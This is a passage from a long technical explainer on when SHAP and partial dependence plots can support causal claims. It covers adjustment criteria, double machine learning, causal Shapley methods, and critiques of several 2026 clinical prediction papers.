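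Timing is a better guide to which features to control for. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises against controlling for anything that happens after the treatment being studied. It adds that variables that precede the treatment can also introduce bias, so timing helps to rule features out but cannot show that the rest are safe to control for.

An analyst who follows this advice has to choose features separately for each plot. The model used to show the total effect of sales calls has to leave out interactions, because calls lead to them. But the analyst has to include sales calls when plotting the effect of interactions, because calls influence both interactions and renewal. A single model that includes both columns cannot show the total effect of each, however accurate it is.

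## Estimating what changing a feature would do

A SHAP plot shows how a model uses a feature. To find out what changing the feature would do to the outcome, an analyst needs a separate estimate, based on assumptions about what influences what. The predictive model can still help, because Zhao and Hastie (2021), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, pointed out that its partial dependence plot has the same formula as a standard estimate of a causal effect. The work has five steps:

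1. Name the intervention.
2. Draw the causal graph.
3. Choose which variables to adjust for, meaning which ones to hold equal when comparing cases.
4. Estimate the effect.
5. Test how much the estimate depends on assumptions that the data cannot check.

### Naming the intervention and drawing the graph

The plotted feature may not be something anyone can change. Zhao and Hastie describe a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Hospitals admitted these patients directly to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Doctors cannot remove a patient's asthma on admission, but they do decide where to send the patient, so the intervention to study is intensive care. Sending asthma patients home because of the model's low risk estimate could do great harm.

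The description should also include how the change will happen. Estimates from past data assume that a value has the same effect however it came about, a condition called consistency. The drug and the diet in the blood pressure example may break this condition, so they need separate estimates.

The graph should include every variable that might influence both the feature and the outcome, even if the data have no column for it. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than drawing one, because a missing arrow means one variable has no direct influence on another. The best people to ask are often those who set the feature's value, such as sales staff, who know what they look at when they offer a discount.

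### Choosing what to adjust for

Pearl's back-door criterion, published in 1993, is a test of whether a set of variables C is enough to adjust for. A back-door path is a route through the graph from the feature to the outcome that starts with an arrow into the feature. After that first arrow, the others can point either way. The set C passes the test if

- no variable in C is a consequence of the feature, and
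- C blocks every back-door path.

C blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path that is not a collider there. A path with a collider is already blocked, unless C contains the collider or one of its consequences. If C passes, the do-formula from the first section, also called the back-door formula, gives the causal effect:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_c E[Y | X = x, C = c] · P(C = c)

Adjusting for a variable can block one path between a treatment and an outcome but open another. Suppose the severity of an illness influences both whether a patient gets a drug and whether the patient recovers. The patient's region influences severity and prescribing, and a gene influences severity and recovery. Adjusting for severity blocks the direct route through it. But severity is also a collider, because region and gene both influence it, so adjusting for it links the two and opens a path from the drug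 through region and gene to recovery. Adjusting for both severity and region blocks all the non-causal paths. Zhao and Hastie use a graph of this shape to show that adjusting for one obvious common cause may not be enough.

For the subscription simulation, the criterion gives a different answer for each feature:

| Effect on renewal of | Adjust for | Possible with the recorded columns? |
|---|---|---|
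| Advertising spend | Monthly usage and last upgrade | Yes |
| Sales calls | Nothing, and leave out consequences such as interactions | Yes |
| Interactions | Sales calls | Yes |
| Discount | Product need | No |
| Bugs reported | Product need and bugs faced | No |

Adjusting for all of a feature's direct causes blocks every back-door path, because each such path enters the feature through one of them. For the advertising row, this means that an analyst who knows exactly how the company sets its advertising budget does not need to know the rest of the graph.

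### When a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect

A PDP averages the prediction f(x, rest_i) over all cases. This is the back-door formula with the model f in place of E[Y | X, C] and all the other features as C. The PDP therefore estimates the causal effect of X if the other features pass the back-door test and the model is accurate. The first condition is hard to meet because it fails if even one of the other features is a consequence of X.

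The second condition also requires more than good predictions overall. In the subscription simulation, the other features pass the test for advertising spend, but the XGBoost model uses advertising as a proxy for usage and upgrade date, so its PDP would show an effect that does not exist. A model can predict renewals well and still be wrong about customers whose advertising spend differs from what their usage would suggest, and the PDP depends on its predictions for those customers. The data must therefore contain cases with different values of the feature at each combination of the others, a condition called overlap.

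If the model is additive in a feature, the dots in the feature's marginal SHAP dependence plot lie on the centred PDP, so the plot has the same causal meaning as the PDP. Otherwise, the PDP is the plot to use.

Zhao and Hastie tried this on house prices in 506 areas of Boston. To read the PDP for air pollution causally, they assumed that pollution affects none of the other columns and that those columns block every back-door path. In three types of model, predicted prices hardly changed with pollution until it reached a high level, then dropped. In the random forest, the ICE curves for individual areas all dropped at the same point. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from something they had not adjusted for.

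Zhao and Hastie treated distance from the city's employment centres differently, since it can influence other columns, such as crime. In the raw data, prices rise with distance, and they take this as the total effect because the other variables are unlikely to determine where a district is. The ICE curves, which hold crime and the other columns fixed, fall with distance. They show a direct effect, with buyers paying more for homes in the nearer of two otherwise similar districts. Zhao and Hastie acknowledge that both interpretations depend on their own judgement about the causal graph.

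ALE plots can also have a causal meaning, but a different one. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, shows that for a feature that is either 0 or 1, ALE is the average change in output from switching the feature to 1 in cases where it was 0, with the other features unchanged. This matches the formula for the natural direct effect, the part of an effect that does not pass through the other features. It describes the real outcome only if there are no hidden common causes between the feature, the other features and the outcome.

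### Double machine learning

Double machine learning estimates an effect without relying on how one predictive model happened to divide the work among its features. For advertising, the steps are:

1. Train a model to predict advertising spend from the adjustment variables. Subtract each prediction from the actual spend. The remainder is the part of advertising that usage, upgrade date and the other controls do not explain.
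2. Train a second model to predict renewal from the same variables, and subtract in the same way.
3. Fit a line that predicts the remainder of renewal from the remainder of advertising. Its slope is the estimated average effect of one more unit of advertising.

The predictions in the first two steps should come from models trained on other cases, because an overfitted model leaves remainders that are too small.

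This procedure removes the shortcut because the renewal model in step 2 does not have advertising as a feature and must rely on usage and upgrade date themselves. If that model misses part of their influence, step 1 gives some protection, because the remainder of advertising should have little connection with either one.

Dillon and colleagues applied the method to advertising with the seven other recorded features as controls. They found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85), which agrees with the true effect of zero, but a high p-value alone does not prove that an effect is zero. In the simulation's code, once usage and upgrade date are fixed, advertising varies only because the company spends a random 90% to 99% of the usage figure. With so little variation, the confidence interval is more informative than the p-value because it shows which effects the data can rule out.

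For discounts, the same method estimated a large negative effect, although the true effect is small and positive. Monthly usage and bug reports contain only some information about product need, so the discount that remains after step 1 is still larger for customers with less need, and the renewal that remains after step 2 is still lower for them.

The two-marker example shows the same failure in exact numbers. The table shows the three steps for marker X1 and length of stay Y, adjusting first for the other marker and then for infection severity, Z.

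| | Adjusting for X2 | Adjusting for Z |
|---|---|---|
| Best prediction of X1 | X2/2 | Z |
| Remainder of X1 | X1 − X2/2 | e1 |
| Variance of this remainder | 2 − 1 + ½ = 3/2 | 1 |
| Best prediction of Y | X2/2 | Z |
| Remainder of Y | Y − X2/2 | e3 |
| Covariance of the two remainders | 1 − ½ − ½ + ½ = ½ | 0 |
| Estimated effect (covariance ÷ variance) | 1/3 | 0 |

Adjusting for X2 gives 1/3, the same false slope as the SHAP plot. With 10,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.31 to 0.35. The estimate would look precise because the interval covers only sampling error.

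Here too, the controls must exclude consequences of the feature. Dillon and colleagues add that controlling for a variable that influences only the feature just makes the estimate less precise. This is true if the controls include every common cause. If one is hidden, such a control can also amplify the bias, as the record of measurement error did in the previous section.

### Testing how fragile the estimate is

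A sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to change the conclusion. In a linear model, leaving out a hidden variable U shifts the estimate by

bias = (change in Y per unit of U) × (difference in average U per unit of X)

with the adjustment variables held fixed in both factors. In the marker example, each unit of severity lengthens the stay by 1. Among patients with the same X2, severity is on average 1/3 higher for each unit of X1. The bias is 1 × 1/3, which accounts for the whole estimate.

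In practice, nobody knows the two factors, so the analyst tries a range of plausible values. If subject experts are confident that the bias is at most 0.1 in either direction, an estimate of 0.33 means a true effect between 0.23 and 0.43. The measured variables help show what is plausible. Adjusting for X2 lowered the slope by 1/6, from 1/2 to 1/3, so a hidden cause would have to produce twice as much bias as X2 to account for the remaining slope. Anyone who thinks the hospital's records miss a cause that important has good reason not to trust the estimate.

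ConfoundingSHAP, Brockschmidt and colleagues' method from the section on common causes, measures such changes for every recorded column. The result shows which columns make the simple comparison of treated and untreated people misleading, and researchers can use it to decide what to record in a new study. It does not explain a prediction or the size of the treatment effect.

In a simulation with 17 columns, the five true common causes ranked highest in repeated runs. Brockschmidt and colleagues also altered the treatment and outcome in data from an HIV trial to create confounding, and the method identified the columns responsible. With the trial's real, randomly assigned treatment, every column had a value near zero, as it should. In a study of heart catheters in intensive care, an illness severity score was among the main sources of bias, which is medically plausible, and the patient's ID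 number contributed almost none.

A value near zero can also mean that adjusting for a column adds bias when some columns are also adjusted for and removes it when others are. The method cannot measure the bias from a hidden cause, but its values for recorded columns can serve as a benchmark, like the change of 1/6 above.

### Experiments and natural experiments

When a common cause is hidden, as with discounts, analysts can find or create variation in the feature that is unrelated to that cause, instead of trying to improve the adjustment. Dillon and colleagues list four ways to do this, and the examples apply them to the subscription company.

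| Design | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | Chance decides which customers get a larger discount | Enough customers, who get the discount assigned to them and do not influence one another |
| Instrumental variable | Randomly chosen customers get an email encouraging them to try a product feature | The email changes how many try it, and affects renewal in no other way |
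| Difference-in-differences | A new discount policy starts in some regions before others | Without the policy, renewals would have changed by the same amount in both groups |
| Regression discontinuity | Customers with revenue over $5,000 a month qualify for a discount | Customers cannot place themselves just above the limit, and nothing else changes there |

Randomising discounts deletes the arrow from product need to discount, so a simple comparison of renewal rates gives the effect.

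The instrumental variable calculation then divides the email's effect on renewal by its effect on trying the feature. Suppose the email raises the share of customers who try the feature by 10 percentage points and the share who renew by 2 points. If the email affects renewal only by getting customers to try the feature, trying it raises the renewal rate by 2/10, or 20 percentage points, among customers who tried it because of the email. The estimate may not apply to customers who would have tried it anyway. Similarly, regression discontinuity gives the effect for customers close to the limit, and difference-in-differences gives it for the regions that changed first.

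Random variation in a feature also makes its SHAP plot more useful. If the company had randomised its discounts before training the renewal model, and the discount affected none of the model's other features, the plot for discounts should be about as reliable as the plot for the economy.

### Shapley values that use causal knowledge

Several methods add causal knowledge to SHAP. Some still explain the model's prediction. Others explain the real outcome, and only these can show what an intervention would do.

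*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposed using only the feature orderings in which known causes come before their effects, and filling in absent features as conditional SHAP does. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), one known fact is enough to start, such as that one feature comes before all the others.

*Causal Shapley values* change the value function instead. *Causal Shapley Values* defines it as

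v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

so setting a feature changes its consequences but not its causes. The method does not need a complete graph, but the analyst has to put the features into ordered groups. For each group, the analyst also has to decide whether the features correlate because they influence one another or because they share a hidden cause.

The paper illustrates the differences with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from season and temperature but uses only the temperature. To add numbers, suppose the model predicts 100 more rentals for each degree above the yearly average of 10°C. The normal temperature is 3°C in winter and 11°C in autumn. On a day of 13°C, the prediction is 300 above average in either season, but the methods divide it differently:

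| | Winter: season | Winter: temperature | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | +300 | 0 | +300 |
| Causal Shapley values | −350 | +650 | +50 | +250 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | −700 | +1,000 | +100 | +200 |

Marginal SHAP explains both days the same way, although 13°C is unusually warm for winter. Asymmetric values give the season full credit for the temperature normal at that time of year. Causal Shapley values average over this ordering and its reverse, so the season gets half that credit.

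The two methods also differ when features share a hidden cause. Asymmetric values, like conditional SHAP, then give a nonzero value to a feature that the model ignores, while causal Shapley values give it zero. Asymmetric values can also change when the analyst adds an ordering that makes no difference to the data. *Causal Shapley Values* gives an example with two independent features that each have a value of 1/4. Declaring that the first precedes the second changes the values to 0 and 1/2.

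Asymmetric values remain attractive because they require less knowledge. Van de Wiel and colleagues chose them for their cancer study because they could assume that genes influence tumour stage, but did not know why the other features correlated with the genes.

*do-Shapley values* replace the model's prediction with the outcome:

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

They require a full causal graph, which may include hidden common causes as long as every effect in the formula is identifiable, meaning that the graph and the data together determine it. In the salary example from the first section, the effect of education is identifiable by adjusting for age but not for seniority.

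Working out a separate formula for every subset of features is impractical. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* therefore trains one simulator of the whole system, in which each variable depends on its direct causes. To simulate an intervention, the simulator overrides the values of the chosen variables and computes the others from their causes.

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that uses the graph to find groups of feature subsets with the same value, then evaluates each group once. If ten features form a chain in which each influences only the next and the last influences the outcome, setting a feature makes those before it irrelevant. A subset's value then depends only on which of its features is closest to the outcome, so the 1,024 subsets have 11 different values, one for each feature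 and one for setting nothing. The saving depends on the graph, and there is none if every feature influences the outcome directly.

Witter and colleagues also prove that all the effects are identifiable if the effect of each single feature is, so an analyst can check identifiability before training anything. Their experiments treated graphs learned from real datasets as the true graphs, so the results show that the calculation is accurate for a given graph. They leave the consequences of using a wrong graph to future work.

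Even a correct do-Shapley value is not the effect of changing one feature. In the subscription simulation, one more sales call raises the log-odds of renewal by about 0.27 in total, or by about 0.16 if the number of interactions is held fixed. If do-Shapley divided the credit between only calls and interactions, it would average these two effects and give about 0.21 per call. A manager deciding whether to make more calls needs the total effect, which comes from comparing E[Y | do(X = x)] at two values of x.

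*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to do without a graph from an expert. It uses the PC algorithm, which starts with links between all variables, removes a link when the two variables are independent once some others are held fixed, and then works out the direction of some of the remaining links. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each feature's effect on the outcome. Causal SHAP multiplies each feature's credit by this strength and rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction.

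In a simulation, smoking and stress caused both lung cancer and coffee drinking. Causal SHAP correctly gave coffee a value of zero, while an ordinary version of SHAP gave it 1.95. On two medical datasets, Ng and colleagues added features to a model in order of importance and measured how well it predicted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 on one dataset and 0.6271 on the other. The best rival method scored 0.8589 and 0.6263, and repeated runs varied by much more than these differences. The test also measures only how much features help prediction, so it cannot show whether the values are causally correct.

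Causal SHAP assumes there are no hidden variables. In the marker example, the PC algorithm would keep the link between each marker and the length of stay, because each pair of variables stays correlated when the third is held fixed. The table compares the methods on that example.

| Method | Explains | Causal knowledge required | Slope for marker X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | Prediction | None | 1/3 |
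| Asymmetric | Prediction | Which features come before others | 3/8 on average |
| Causal Shapley | Prediction | Order of groups, and why features within a group correlate | 1/3 |
| do-Shapley | Outcome | Full graph with identifiable effects | 0, if the graph has no path from the markers to the stay |
| Causal SHAP | Prediction, reweighted by estimated effects on the outcome | No hidden variables | Unreliable, because severity is hidden |

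Causal Shapley values give the false slope even with the correct graph, because the model's predictions depend on the marker. do-Shapley gives zero only if the analyst has already assumed that the markers do not affect the stay. If the graph includes both a possible effect of the markers and the hidden severity, the effect is not identifiable, and the check by Witter and colleagues would show this at the start.

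### When nobody knows the graph

The usual objection to these methods is that people rarely know the causal graph. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, make this argument and try to manage with less. They study yes-or-no features and measure how much the average prediction changes when a feature switches from 0 to 1, which is the difference between the two points of its PDP. They prove that this change is nonzero exactly for the direct causes of the outcome if

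- there are no hidden variables,
- no feature is a consequence of the outcome,
- the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly, and
- the data show every dependence that the graph implies, so that no influences cancel out.

The analyst then needs to know only that no feature is a consequence of the outcome. With 20 features, that is 20 facts, instead of the roughly 200 needed to order every pair of features.

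The theorem still depends on strong conditions. The XGBoost renewal model violates the third condition because its predictions depend on advertising. When there are hidden causes, Cheng and colleagues also accept features that act as proxies for them, so the two blood markers would qualify as proxies for severity. Accepting proxies is reasonable when a doctor wants to know whether a model has learned something medically sensible, but it gives no reason to treat either marker.

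A stronger reply to the objection is that reading a SHAP plot causally also assumes a graph. Someone who takes the slope as the feature's total effect on the outcome assumes that the two have no hidden common cause and that no other feature is a consequence of either. These assumptions are usually harder to believe than a graph drawn by someone who has thought about the subject, and nobody can criticise them if they stay unstated.

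Zhao gives an example in which the explanation of even a simple program depends on the causal graph. Two features, X1 and X2, are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The program uses only X2, which it outputs unchanged. If X2 is the product of X1 and a hidden random sign, flipping X1 in the world flips X2 and therefore the output, even though the data look exactly the same as they would if X1 had no effect on X2.

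This reply shows that an assumption is unavoidable, but not that a drawn graph is correct. A wrong graph can produce a precise but false estimate, and people may trust that estimate more because the method is formal. Analysts can limit the risk by repeating the estimate for every graph that experts consider plausible and reporting the range. They also rarely need the whole graph. The people who set the advertising budget can name its two direct causes, and both are in the data. The sales staff can explain that they offer discounts in response to a need that nobody records, which is enough to show that the company should run an experiment.

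## Judging a causal claim made from a SHAP plot

Many medical papers with SHAP plots warn readers that the plots do not show causation. The warning helps only if the paper's conclusions are consistent with it, and four prediction studies from 2026 differ widely in how well they follow it.

*Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether fertility treatment would lead to a live birth. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome* (Luo, Xia and colleagues, 2026) predicted which patients with bleeding in the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, would be severely disabled or dead at three months. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* (Abegaz and Frietze, 2026) studied people taking GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, which treat diabetes and obesity.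 *Development of an Interpretable Triage Tool for Colorectal Polyp Risk Stratification* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicted who had polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, to help decide who should have a colonoscopy first.

| Study | Data | Model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 7,773 egg retrievals at one centre | Gradient boosting, 8 features | 0.76 |
| Luo and colleagues | 254 patients at one hospital, 56 with a poor outcome | Random forest, 14 features | 0.81 |
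| Abegaz and Frietze (weight) | 11,420 patients in a US research programme | Random forest and XGBoost | 0.94 |
| Ye and colleagues | 4,108 people aged 50 to 74, 816 with polyps | LightGBM (boosted trees), 21 features | Just below 0.672 |

The AUC is the C-statistic for a yes-or-no outcome. It measures how often the model ranks a person with the outcome above one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5.

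### Comparing the caveats with the conclusions

One way to judge a recommendation is to ask whether it would still make sense if the feature had no effect on the outcome. Most of what Fu and colleagues recommend passes this test. They suggest using the predictions to counsel patients and giving priority to collecting the eight features. Both suggestions make sense as long as the predictions are accurate. Fu and colleagues also give the fullest warning of the four, writing that a feature's importance "should not be read as evidence that modifying that variable would causally change" the chance of a live birth.

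Abegaz and Frietze also warn that their predictors "should not be interpreted as causal determinants of treatment response". Yet in their conclusion they call body measurements "central determinants of weight improvement" and call the duration of diabetes and starting blood sugar "key drivers" of blood sugar control.

Much of the finding about weight follows from how the study defined improvement. It counted patients as improved if their BMI was below 30 about six months after they started the drug. Someone who starts at 31 has to lose just over 3% of their weight to get there, while someone who starts at 40 has to lose more than 25%. The entry criteria did not require a starting BMI of 30 or more, so a person who began at 29 and stayed there would also count as improved. A low starting BMI therefore predicts improvement even if the drug works equally well for everyone. When the researchers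 redefined improvement as losing at least 5% of starting weight, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.72. Removing starting BMI under the original definition lowered the AUC only to 0.90, but starting weight carries much of the same information.

Abegaz and Frietze hope that such models will identify the patients "most likely to benefit" from the drugs. Everyone in their data took one of these drugs, so the model can learn which patients ended up with a low BMI but not which would have done worse without treatment.

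In the polyp study, Ye and colleagues write that the contribution of BMI changes "from protective to causative" above 25. Their only causal caveat comes near the end, where they say that data from a single point in time cannot support definitive causal conclusions. Some of their descriptions also conflict with their data. They report a risk threshold at age 50, with lower risk in younger participants, but nobody in the study was younger than 50. The SHAP values for waist circumference fall sharply above 85 cm, yet in the discussion they treat 85 cm as consistent with research that links larger waists to more polyps.

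The paper's main recommendation, to send people with a high predicted risk for colonoscopy first, does not depend on causation, because a test that looks for polyps is worth doing if polyps are likely, whatever caused them. The problem is with the predictions. According to the paper, the results of a 69-year-old with a family history of polyps call for "an immediate colonoscopy", but this person's predicted risk is 0.178, below the average of 0.198. The "low-risk" example has a predicted risk of 0.143, which is also above the referral cut-off of 0.1395, so the tool would refer both.

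### What a threshold on a dependence plot means

Several of these studies read critical values from dependence plots. *Early risk stratification of sepsis-related liver injury via machine learning* describes a common method of smoothing the SHAP values and taking the point where they cross zero as a potential risk threshold.

This method finds a threshold even when there isn't one. Suppose a model's log-odds of a poor outcome rise by 0.02 for every extra heartbeat per minute, with no bend anywhere. With marginal SHAP, a patient's value for heart rate is

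φ = 0.02 × (heart rate − average heart rate)

The dots cross zero at the feature's average in the background data. Switching the background data from a ward where the average is 81 to one where it is 95 moves the "threshold" from 81 to 95, even though the model is the same. Below the crossing, the feature is "protective" only compared with the average patient.

The live birth study shows that the crossing and the bend can be in different places. Fu and colleagues report these average SHAP values for the woman's age:

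| Age | 37 | 38 | 40 | 43 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP value | +0.02 | −0.16 | −0.51 | −1.63 | −2.33 |

The values cross zero between 37 and 38 without an abrupt change. They fall by about 0.18 a year from 37 to 40, and about twice as fast after that.

A real bend in the plot can still be due to chance in the sample. Luo and colleagues report that a heart rate above 90, a temperature above 37 °C and a BMI above 30 "all elevated the risk of poor outcome". Judging by the average and spread of BMI in their data, only about 20 of the 254 patients had a BMI above 30. The researchers acknowledge having about four poor outcomes per candidate feature, when the usual advice is at least ten. But that ratio counts only the 14 features that remained after selection. The selection started with 1,215 features, or about 22 for each of the 56 poor outcomes.

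An interval from a single training run can make a threshold look far more precise than it is, and refitting the model on resampled data gives a better idea of the uncertainty. *Interpretable Machine Learning Model for Survival Prediction in Pediatric Adrenocortical Tumors* found a tumour volume cut-off of 133.9 mL in a single training run, with a 95% interval of 119.7 to 138.8 mL. Over 500 refits, the median cut-off was about 190 mL and the interval ran from 127 to 910 mL.

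Papers describe such values differently. *Predicting Long‐Term Depression Progression in Parkinson's Disease* uses SHAP to look for "clinically actionable thresholds". *Development, internal testing, and external validation of an interpretable machine-learning model*, a study of blood clots after surgery, describes the crossings as transition regions of the fitted model and says they are not treatment targets or evidence of causal effects. The second description matches what SHAP calculates.

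### What a causal graph and counterfactuals add

Luo and colleagues add two steps that seem to bring their analysis closer to showing causation. Their model uses eight features describing the bleed's texture on a CT scan, plus age, temperature, BMI, heart rate, breathing rate and a consciousness score.

The researchers first drew a causal graph from medical knowledge. In this graph, age and BMI may influence the texture of the bleed and the patient's vital signs, and these may influence the outcome. Drawing the graph opens its assumptions to criticism, and the researchers say clearly that it only suggests hypotheses. If BMI acts through texture and vital signs, these are mediators, and plots from a model that includes them cannot show BMI's total effect. The researchers still read every plot from the same 14-feature model, so the graph did not change their analysis.

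The graph also doesn't make up for missing common causes. A severe bleed could raise a patient's heart rate and temperature and also make recovery less likely. Blood had reached the fluid-filled spaces of the brain in 46% of patients with a poor outcome and 14% of the others. Neither the presence of blood in these spaces nor the volume of the bleed is among the 14 features, because the selection kept features that helped prediction. The consciousness score probably captures some of the severity, but not all of it. The discussion credits the volume of the bleed with considerable influence on the predictions, although the model doesn't use it.

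The second step is a counterfactual analysis. The researchers altered the imaging features of a borderline patient whom the model had wrongly classified as high-risk, and the predicted risk changed considerably. This shows how the model responds to changes in that patient's features, which a SHAP value alone does not. However, the analysis assumes that a patient with the altered features could exist. All eight texture features come from the same scan, so changing some and keeping the others may produce a combination that no real bleed could have.

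Luo and colleagues take the result to support the idea that uneven density within the bleed carries independent information about recovery. However, changing any feature a model relies on will change its prediction. To test their idea, they would have to compare the accuracy of models with and without the imaging features on new patients.

Their wording also becomes more confident as the paper goes on. In the results, the texture features "may reflect" uneven clotting and leaking blood vessels. In the conclusion, the same features "effectively reflect" pathological differences within the bleed, although the study did not examine any tissue. Their advice on treatment is more careful. They suggest closer monitoring and blood pressure control for high-risk patients only if the model passes external validation, and they say trials must show whether using it helps patients.

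### Three ways to state a finding

The same pattern in a plot can lead to a claim about the model, the data or an intervention, and each kind of claim needs different evidence. In the GLP-1 study, patients who used insulin had a lower predicted chance of reaching the blood sugar target.

| Claim about | Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model predicts a lower chance of success when the record shows insulin use | Change the insulin entry for each patient and compare the predictions |
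| The data | Patients who use insulin reach the target less often | Compare the observed rates in the two groups, with confidence intervals |
| An intervention | Stopping insulin would help patients reach the target | A trial, or an estimate that adjusts for how advanced the diabetes is |

The third claim is probably false, and acting on it could be dangerous. Abegaz and Frietze themselves note that insulin use is often a marker of more advanced diabetes. *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer* points out that SHAP values are not adjusted associations like those from a regression, so a claim that insulin users do worse than otherwise similar patients also needs its own analysis.

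In the live birth study, the researchers coloured the plot for age by embryo quality. Suppose the plot showed an interaction in which a high embryo score raised the prediction more for women over 40.

| Claim about | Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A high embryo score raises the predicted log-odds of a live birth more for women over 40 | Marginal SHAP interaction values that persist when the model is retrained |
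| The data | The gap in live birth rates between high and low scores is larger among women over 40 | Observed rates in all four groups, with a confidence interval for the difference between the two gaps |
| An intervention | Transferring two embryos instead of one helps women over 40 more | A trial that assigns the number of embryos at random, with enough women in both age groups |

The first claim is about log-odds and the second is about rates, so one can be true without the other. The third claim needs a stated intervention because the embryo score combines the quality of the embryos with their number. A score of 3 means one high-quality embryo, and a score of 4 means one high-quality embryo and one of lower quality. Raising the score from 3 to 4 therefore means adding a lower-quality embryo.

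The threshold for heart rate in the haemorrhage study can also support three claims:

| Claim about | Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Predicted risk rises more steeply once the heart rate entered passes 90 | ICE curves from models refitted on resampled data |
| The data | Poor outcomes become more common faster above 90 than below it | Outcomes from many more patients, showing that a bend near 90 fits better than a steady rise |
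| An intervention | Keeping the heart rate below 90 improves recovery | A trial that randomly assigns patients to different heart rate targets |

### Generating hypotheses and finding errors

Researchers often defend SHAP plots as a source of hypotheses. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) accept this use but argue against using the plots to confirm a hypothesis. They simulated 81 datasets and, for each one, compared the most accurate model's SHAP values with the true relationships. SHAP usually recovered the direction of the effects and the ranking of the features well. In the worst cases, though, the correlation between the SHAP ranking and the true ranking fell to about 0.5, even when the model predicted well. The simulations had no hidden common causes, so real data could produce worse results.

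A hypothesis also has to be testable. "Keeping the heart rate below 90 improves recovery" specifies an intervention and a result that would refute it. There is no obvious experiment for testing the importance of a texture feature called Wavelet_0079. The test needs new data, because the pattern is already in the data that suggested it. Simpler tools can also suggest hypotheses. In the simulations by Flaxman and colleagues, plain correlation tracked the true effects at least as well as SHAP did. SHAP plots are probably more useful for suggesting curves and interactions, which a single correlation cannot show.

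Using the plots to find errors is easier to justify, because this use concerns the model itself. In the GLP-1 study, for example, starting BMI dominated the model's predictions, which is a good reason to recheck how the researchers defined success.

But a surprising pattern does not always mean that something is wrong with the model. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated 20,000 hospital patients and trained XGBoost to diagnose kidney disease. The model had an AUC of 0.80 on new cases, and its predicted risks matched the observed rates. Three of its SHAP results would mislead anyone looking for causes:

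- Insulin was the strongest predictor although it had no effect, because diabetes was not among the features.
- Smoking was the weakest, because it caused kidney disease through high blood pressure, which the model already included.
- Older age lowered the predicted risk although it raised the true risk. Age and kidney disease both lead to hospital admission, and the data included only people in hospital.

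The age pattern is correct for hospital patients but would probably not hold for other people. The plot is therefore a reason to be careful about where to use the model, but not a reason to reject it.

This complicates the advice in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) to check whether the influential features fit established knowledge. The paper says that a model fails if its main explanations depend mostly on features without a plausible mechanism. Applying this check could mean rejecting the kidney model, which predicts well, and accepting a model whose patterns are plausible but confounded. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* (2025) warns about both mistakes and argues that trust should come from rigorous validation and from studies of how a model affects care. An implausible pattern is still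 worth investigating because it may reveal a coding error or an unsuitable group of patients.

### When a caveat is not enough

An accurate caveat helps a careful reader interpret the rest of the paper, but many people read only the abstract, and none of the four abstracts includes the causal warning. Claims can also grow stronger as others repeat them. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* (2026) compares diabetes guidelines with the research they cite, and argues that a jump to causal language should always be justified by good causal inference.

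Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, a similar method, and found that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data, not just in the model. Among papers in leading journals, the figure was 16.1%. The review did not cover medicine, and it counted claims about associations as well as causes, so it does not show how common causal claims are in medical SHAP studies.

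Rewording each causal claim is more useful than adding a general warning. Abegaz and Frietze, for example, called body measurements "central determinants" of weight improvement. They could have written that patients with a lower starting BMI were more likely to have a BMI below 30 six months later. That wording is true whatever the cause, and it makes the arithmetic behind the finding easy to see.
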